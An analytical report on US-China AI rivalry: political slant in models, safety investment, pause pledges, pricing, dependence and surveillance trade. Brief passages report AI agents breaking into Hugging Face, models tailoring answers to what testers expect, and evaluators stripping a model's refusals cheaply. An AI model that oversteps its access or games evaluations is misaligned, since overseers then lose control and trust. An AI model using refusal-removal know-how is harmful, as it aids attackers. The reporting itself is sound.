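American models show the same tendency. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to the *Nature* study, put 828 political questions to nine models in both languages and had a panel of AI models judge which answer was more favourable. For every model, the panel tended to judge the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

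The follow-up also shows how a measure can mislead. In a direct comparison between models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages. Yet its Chinese answers about China were more pro-China than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons. That figure looks almost balanced because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. Refusals could mislead too, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in at least one language, slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Pro at 22.5%, and the researchers left those questions out.

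Training text is one likely reason for the language effect, and Ozerov's results suggest that models also guess what the user wants to hear. Telling a model that it worked for a company in the United States generally reduced its pro-China lean, while some models leaned further towards China when told that they worked for one in mainland China. Forcing yes-or-no answers also changed the results, and more models then reasoned about what the tester expected. Chinese models usually became less pro-China when Ozerov ran them as coding agents. A single percentage for "Chinese models" therefore applies only to the language, format and setting in which it was measured.

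### Can a company remove the politics?

Foreign companies that build on Chinese models can try to remove the political content by retraining them, but tests of this have had mixed results. The Swedish government ran one such test, and the Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers struggled to remove the embedded narratives. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a more encouraging case. A DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model that researchers had distilled from it responded that the evidence showed there were. Ozerov found that some modified versions of Qwen were less pro-China than the original, though they still occasionally produced its pro-China content. Retraining probably works best on topics that the developer thinks to check.

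Political training may also have effects outside politics. Just Security reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects. R1 is also now an old model.

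### Do these differences change people's views?

AI models can change political opinions. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* cites evidence from earlier research that messages written by large language models shift attitudes about as much as arguments written by humans.

Models may influence even users who don't ask for an opinion. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts favoured that side more, and their own opinions in a later survey had moved in the same direction. This makes it more worrying that, as Ozerov found, some models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China while doing routine tasks. One of these was OpenAI's newest image model.

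People who know a subject may recognise a slanted answer or a refusal. Pan and Xu expect more harm to people unfamiliar with it, because they may never learn that something is missing. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong, and a tourist would be unlikely to suspect censorship.

However, these persuasion experiments used models that researchers had instructed to take a side, usually in a single session. No published experiment seems to have given people ordinary Chinese or American models for months and then compared their views. Such a study could randomly assign volunteers in a third country to one model or the other, let them use it for work or school, and later ask them about Taiwan, human rights and some unrelated topics. It would need many participants, because most people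 rarely ask a chatbot about Chinese politics and the average effect is probably small. It would also have to run in several languages, because the same model can give quite different answers in Spanish and Chinese.

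## What developers invest in safety when rivals are close

The best signs of how much a developer gave up for safety are staffing, compute, testing time and delayed releases, though companies disclose little about any of them. Tests of a model's safeguards can't show this, because the results depend on the developer's skill and aims as well as its effort. Competition appears to have sometimes made American developers hurry their safety work, but in most documented cases the rivals were other American companies.

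### Staff, compute and testing time

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Five returned the survey, and only Zhipu gave a number. It reported "10+" people, in a team that works on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their teams but didn't give their size. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Such estimates depend on who counts as safety staff, since many engineers' work serves both safety and sales.

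Compute is even harder to trace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and split their use about evenly between serving customers and research. OpenAI has not published how much of the research half went to safety. The 5% figure in Gan's race model, described earlier, is an assumption for the same reason.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* magazine reported that year that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, wrote on leaving that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint was about commercial priorities, and he did not blame China.

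The most direct evidence that competition reduces safety investment comes from testing time. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. That is plausible, and if each day's testing now covers more, the number of days is a crude measure. But some of the newspaper's sources had done the testing themselves and thought it was less thorough than before.

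Google had reacted to a rival in a similar way. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT became popular, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products.

Outside testers still get little time with models, according to the 2026 survey. Only two companies disclosed the longest period of continuous access they had given a tester before release, and both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three". Many teams at OpenAI were already using the model when its outside tests ended. Testers' capacity is also limited. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to evaluate it, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because the two were already working on a longer assessment.

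### What the AI Safety Index measures

For the index, seven outside experts graded the nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The overall score is on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Two of the six subjects are shown separately here because they give very different impressions of the Chinese companies.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
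| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Zhipu (China) | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba (China) | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese developers average 0.74, a gap of about one grade. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large.

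Some of the national gap comes from differences in disclosure. The risk assessment grade depends heavily on tests that companies have documented, and all three Chinese developers failed it. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing can get the same risk assessment grade as one that doesn't test at all. Zhipu and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a grade that also uses public safety test results and evidence on privacy, incidents and military work. Chinese developers also give regulators material that foreign graders never see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it gave the graders a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias.

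But for at least one release, the difference was in the testing itself, not only in disclosure. Zhipu answered the survey and said it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model, whereas the four other companies that responded had all used outside testers.

Published safety reports are also rare in China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers had published a safety report for 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the releases are probably small variants of earlier models, for which nobody would expect a full report. We also can't tell from this figure how large the national difference is without the same count for American releases.

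The developers at the frontier do best in the index, while Mistral, which is well behind them, comes last. If close competition were the only influence on safety investment, the frontier developers should do worst, because they have the most to lose from a delay. Competition may still reduce their investment, though. The leading companies have more money, attract more scrutiny and build more dangerous models, all of which give them reasons to spend on safety, and they might spend much more if they had no rivals.

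Changes over time are a little more informative. Of the eight companies graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, four received a lower overall grade, three stayed level and only Meta improved. However, the institute added a panel member and two indicators between the two rounds, so some of the decline may come from changes in the grading. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also intends the index to create reputational pressure that offsets the pressure of competition, and this aim gives it a reason to emphasise failures.

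### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies openly address competition in their written policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards it needs before releasing a dangerous model. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

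Google DeepMind's policy had a similar condition by February 2025. It recommends some precautions to the whole industry and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt them too.

Anthropic moved further from its original position. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to build something equally dangerous without them. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The index's graders want it to restore the earlier commitment and conclude that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all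 weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the companies did this before governments had replaced the promises with anything durable.

The companies have a reasonable argument for these conditions. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second company that withholds its own model may lose customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic's change also has a plausible defence, since a company that stops and falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI.

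The least careful developer can set the standard for the rest. Suppose three companies each test for eight weeks and each allows itself to match a rival's safeguards. One cuts its testing to five weeks, and the others follow. If another then cuts to three, the first can match it. OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would be judging its own adjustment while it was losing customers.

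A developer can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested an international mechanism to slow or pause development, which would require the leading developers to take part and prove that they had slowed. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less because its competitors would carry on. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the proposal was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. A company making such an offer gives up nothing until everyone else accepts, so the offer alone can't show whether it is genuine. It may still be useful, because in a stag hunt each side needs to know that the other would rather cooperate.

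None of these conditions distinguishes between foreign and domestic rivals. A reckless release by xAI could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as one by Moonshot. The policies therefore show that developers expect competition to affect their safeguards, but not which competitors matter most.

### Commitments and rules in China

Chinese developers had promised less to begin with. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a set of safety commitments through an industry association. They promised measures such as dedicated safety teams and red-teaming, but set no level of danger at which a company would have to stop. Zhipu had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, under which each company was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. In the 2026 survey, Zhipu said it had not yet published one.

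Zhipu reported having all five emergency measures listed in the survey, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. It also said it had a written policy to notify the regulator if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk; OpenAI said it had no such policy. But Zhipu has not published a framework, so outsiders can't tell where its threshold lies or whether any model could realistically exceed it.

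Unlike company promises, state requirements bind a Chinese developer even when a competitor has cut corners. All public AI services must pass a security assessment. But the rules described in the previous section deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public, and a developer could satisfy them without testing whether its model can escape human control or help with a biological attack.

This may be changing. Thorbecke reports that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document from September 2026, includes loss of control. Officials have also announced plans for a law that would cover AI systems from development to retirement. Until China passes such a law, developers must guess how much of this testing the government wants. The index's graders describe the Chinese companies' approach as "complete passivity" because the companies leave the gravest risks to the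 government. The criticism is fair, but a company that waits for the state to regulate a danger is not necessarily cutting safety because of a race.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Companies' actions this year are a better test than their policies, because some companies did slow down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A company with close rivals can evidently pause for a while if an incident alarms it enough.

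The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By early September, Anthropic had made some temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

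On 12 September Amodei published the first of the two essays on pacing. The same day, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that outside evaluators would have lasting access to Anthropic's safety practices. Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support for pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowing down may still be a good idea, but a company in first place has an interest in everyone doing so, which is a good reason to let someone else write the rules.

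Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Antitrust law usually benefits customers by preventing companies from agreeing to hold back their products, but it may also discourage an agreement that would protect customers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance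 from regulators.

On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: the chipmaker Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan reports that the Accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. The audits could raise safety investment if they reveal which companies neglect it. But the Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and no Chinese company signed it.

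The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, was more international. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the call's supporters, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither document requires companies to delay a model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

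### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for the others. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees would move from advancing the frontier to work such as alignment. If Olson's estimate is roughly right, this greatly increases the number of people working on safety.

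Judging by Amodei's estimates, Anthropic risks more against OpenAI than against DeepSeek by pausing pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as estimating that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead over a Chinese one.

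The delay seems to have given the world very little extra time. In an analysis published by Lifland, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, while its competitors carry on with all their work. The estimate comes from a model of an unprecedented event, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence. It also leaves out any benefit from better security or from the work of the 100 transferred employees, which could matter more than the lost time.

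Anthropic's other voluntary step may slow AI development more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model, but the total is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

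Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days Anthropic will wait voluntarily. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition shortens Anthropic's wait. An American law would probably do little to slow DeepSeek or Alibaba, yet Amodei would accept the longer wait if the law required it. This suggests that American rivals are the main obstacle to a longer voluntary wait, and that Amodei thinks the lead over China is large enough to allow the delay. However, Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, so it may have chosen a short period partly to find out what goes wrong.

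Lifland goes much further and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead of China. American companies currently seem to go faster than that because they are competing with one another.

### When safety pays

Competition can also make companies invest more in safety. The clearest recent examples come from China, where several developers took precautions in autumn 2026 while they were competing hard for users. Thorbecke describes these:

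- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, and was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of the gravest risks.
- DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

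These steps differ considerably in cost. A report costs little compared with a training run. Moonshot gave up a feature that some customers would have paid for, which is safety investment in the strict sense. Alibaba's decision is hard to interpret because a company can also make more money from a closed model. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, and adds that a government preoccupied with control has little reason to tolerate machines that might escape its control. This explanation seems right, and it doesn't require Chinese leaders to share American fears about extinction.

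American developers have commercial reasons for caution too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, on national security grounds, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model. After such an order, a company may find that more testing before release costs less than losing a product afterwards. New laws also encourage caution. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines approached under European and American rules.

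Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its delay either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of rules for everyone or decided that six weeks wouldn't affect profits.

This kind of competition works best for visible safety, because customers, regulators and investors respond to what they can see. A bank can compare two models' resistance to hijacking before it buys one. It can't easily check whether a developer monitors its research agents, and most of the harm would fall on others if those agents escaped. A developer can also lose customers by being cautious. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, then lost its contract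 there. xAI was among the companies seeking military work.

### Separating foreign rivals from domestic ones

The best-known case of an American developer responding to a Chinese rival came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days later, but it had already announced that model for about that time, and nobody has shown that it dropped any tests to meet the date. Altman's statement is good evidence that a Chinese release can make an American company want to hurry, but much weaker evidence that safety investment fell.

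The reports of shortened safety testing in April 2025 are limited evidence about competition between countries, because the rivals they name are American. DeepSeek's success earlier that year may have added to the pressure without anyone mentioning it. New models from Google, xAI and Chinese developers often come out within weeks of each other, so the timing of a cut rarely shows which rival prompted it.

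Executives' explanations are not conclusive evidence of how competition affects safety spending, because executives have reasons to blame whichever rivals suit their business. Safety spending can also rise because models have become more dangerous, which could hide the effect of competition. A company that doubles its safety staff while the danger triples may still be spending less on safety than it would without close rivals.

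To separate the two kinds of competition, researchers would need several companies' internal monthly records of days of testing, staff and compute used for safety, and releases that managers postponed or brought forward. They could then compare what happened after unexpected releases by American and Chinese rivals. Suppose a company normally tests for 30 days, but tests for 20 after a surprise release from an American rival and 27 after an equally impressive one from a Chinese rival. The American release would then have shortened testing by ten days and the Chinese one by three. A dozen such cases would be far more convincing than one, because any single release may coincide with a funding deadline or a technical problem.

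The new American rule on foreign data centres could help researchers separate the effects of foreign and domestic competition. If it slows Chinese developers after February 2027 while the American companies stay close to one another, only the pressure from abroad will fall. American testing times should then lengthen if Chinese competition was keeping them short. If they don't change, domestic competition is more likely to be keeping them short, or executives may not believe that China has fallen behind. Researchers could also study chatbots for the Chinese public, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. Cuts to those chatbots' safeguards would be hard to attribute to American competition, except where a developer sells the same model abroad.

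Companies are unlikely to publish records this detailed, because doing so would reveal their release plans. But auditors working under the White House Accord could collect them confidentially and report only the averages. Anthropic's permanent outside evaluators could start sooner, by recording how many days of testing each model gets and which competitor's release, if any, came just before a schedule change.

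## Effects on prices, access, dependence and surveillance around the world

Most people live in countries that build no frontier models. They have little influence on how carefully American and Chinese developers test their systems, but the rivalry affects what they pay for AI, which suppliers they can choose and what their governments can buy. Some of these effects would occur even if all the leading developers were in one country.

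### Prices and free offers

In September 2026 the best open-weight model, almost certainly a Chinese one, scored three points below the leading closed model on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. These figures imply that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the leading closed model, a wider price gap than the one between the leading closed model and the open-weight model. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes the figures from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

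The clearest price war began when DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, at about 2 yuan ($0.28) per million tokens of output. Within about two weeks, ByteDance launched a model at what it said was more than 99% below the industry's normal price, Alibaba cut one of its prices by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. No technical advance lowers costs that much in two weeks, so the companies must have given up profit or sold at a loss. But they were all Chinese companies competing for Chinese customers.

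It is less clear whether DeepSeek's R1 led American companies to cut prices. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40, 63% less than its predecessor o1-mini, and let people use it for free in ChatGPT. However, OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1 came out, and a newer small model would probably have been cheaper anyway. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and said that better software had made the same model cheaper to run. That may be true, but without rivals OpenAI could have kept the savings instead of lowering the price.

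Over longer periods, technical progress probably affects prices more than any one competitor does. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That means the price halved about every three months, all before R1 was released. The cheapest model at the end of that period was Google's.

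Open weights make it a little easier to separate the two causes. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition among them should push its price towards the cost of running it. The developer of a closed model controls who can sell it, so its price can stay well above that cost, though nobody outside the developers knows by how much.

Low prices may also be temporary. DeepSeek ended an introductory offer in February 2025 and nearly quadrupled the price of output from its V3 model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), leading Chinese developers are operating at heavy losses, supported by state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

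Competition can widen access to AI in a country without a frontier model, as it did in India. In 2025 Perplexity, Google and OpenAI each offered large numbers of Indians at least a year of a paid plan for free. All three companies are American, and they were mainly competing with each other for a very large group of future customers.

### Who uses which models

In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries (the "global North") had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. In Singapore the figure was about 61%. Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's share of the market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It found DeepSeek two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions.

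In Belarus, Cuba and Russia, these shares are weak evidence of people's preferences because OpenAI does not offer its services there. In Africa, DeepSeek's app has the advantage of being free. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, based its estimates on activity on its own products and adjusted for other devices. This method is weakest where most people go online by phone, as they do in much of Africa.

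Software developers are a different market, and Chinese models do very well in it. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the House committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That finding comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for an AI Manhattan Project.

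Neither figure measures how many people use Chinese AI. One company's software may download the same model thousands of times, while another company may download it once and serve a million customers. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who compare models, and its figures don't include people who use ChatGPT directly. So Chinese models can lead among developers while American chatbots lead among the public in most countries.

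Some use is also not publicly visible. Jin and colleagues find that researchers at American companies mention Chinese open models in their papers, but that these models hardly ever appear in American patents. They suspect that lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of such models. Another possible reason is that patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, and many Chinese models are newer than that.

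### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this hidden use, with three companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on each. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

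The chairs concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They also found that American developers had no comparable open-weight model. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairs make three main security arguments. First, they fear a repeat of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Second, a company that adopts a model also adopts its developer's hidden choices, and a buyer may not know which model is inside a product. Third, the models can help attackers. Bot Mutiny reports that, in an assessment cited by the committees, evaluators cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. According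 to the foreword, the hacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product, and building American open-weight alternatives. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, supported the report's argument. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes him as saying that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

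Opponents had mostly made their case earlier, when people expected the Trump administration to restrict open models. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions", which they said could stifle competition or drive innovation abroad (Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that American companies should remain free to use Chinese open models (Liang (2026), in *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta has released many of its own. In August, Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

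The committees' own evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash said it could need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer, and the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The argument about hidden behaviour is stronger, because a model can write insecure code on any server. The hacking argument is a good reason to worry about the release of dangerous open-weight models, but not about Airbnb using a model for customer service, because an attacker can download the same model whether or not American companies use it.

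### How users come to depend on a supplier

Dependence is a bigger problem for a country that has neither its own models nor its own chips. A hospital that keeps its records with one cloud company and builds its software around that company's databases must rewrite the software and move the data to leave. Most AI programs run on Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own programming software, so another maker's chips may be cheaper to buy but expensive to switch to. A shared technical standard can make switching easier. DeepSeek accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a customer can often change suppliers by editing a few lines of code.

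The supplier's government can also interfere. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. The case did not involve AI, but many companies get their AI through the same cloud accounts.

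A downloaded model is safer in this respect because nobody can switch it off from abroad, but its owner still depends on the developer for improvements. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A country might then be left with a model that still works but becomes increasingly outdated.

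### Two governments that paid for their own models

These worries are one reason governments fund *sovereign AI*, meaning models or data centres under national control. Another is that commercial developers have little incentive to make their models work well in languages with few paying customers.

Singapore announced a S$70 million (about US$52 million) programme in December 2023 to develop language models for South-East Asia. AI Singapore, the national programme, trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, and they had at most 7 billion parameters. It later found it more practical to adapt foreign models, first from Meta and Google and then, in November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen version ranked first among open models of up to 200 billion parameters on a test of South-East Asian languages, though AI Singapore runs that test itself, so the result isn't entirely independent evidence.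 The region still got a useful model for a small fraction of the cost of a frontier one, but it was built on a Chinese company's model.

South Korea wanted more independence and budgeted more for it, about 530 billion won ($380 million). In August 2025 the government picked five teams to build Korean models and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, NC AI and Naver, which is one of the country's largest internet companies. Naver had used a component from Qwen to process images, which broke the rule that the models must be the teams' own work. LG's model did best. South Korea therefore has several capable developers, but they train mostly on Nvidia chips, and the government and Korean companies have arranged to buy more than 260,000 of these chips.

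Both programmes built skills and improved performance in local languages. Neither removed the need for foreign technology, and probably no country of similar size could do so soon. The programmes may be more valuable as insurance against a supplier withdrawing, because engineers who have adapted one foreign model can adapt another.

### Trade in surveillance systems

Governments were buying AI for surveillance long before ChatGPT. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals for facial recognition and related systems between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. They started from the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report, then searched for more deals by the companies it named and by 2,878 surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Research assistants checked the deals by hand.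 China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. In "smart city" systems, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

Because China is a large exporter in general, the economists compared its exports of surveillance AI with its exports of other advanced technology, such as robots and drones. After accounting for distance and the size of economies, they found that China was no more likely than other countries to export those other technologies to a given country. Its advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI. On a similar comparison, China was 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. The difference for American exports was close to zero.

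Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in a year of unusually high unrest (one standard deviation above normal). They found no such pattern in mature democracies or in imports from the United States. The result is suggestive, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis and barely reaches it in versions with more controls.

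Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance systems in years of unrest tended to end up with less free and fair elections. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that the systems caused this. They think a government that is tightening control may both buy surveillance systems and weaken elections, and they find that it also buys more weapons from China at such times. Purchases from the United States were associated with a decline in election quality of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain. Of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese systems during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

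China accounted for about a quarter of the deals made by autocracies and weak democracies in this study's main sample. On average, each of these countries made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with China and 0.8 with the United States. Companies from other countries supplied about two thirds. The study mostly counts deals without accounting for their value, relies on what companies and the press reported, and ends in 2021.

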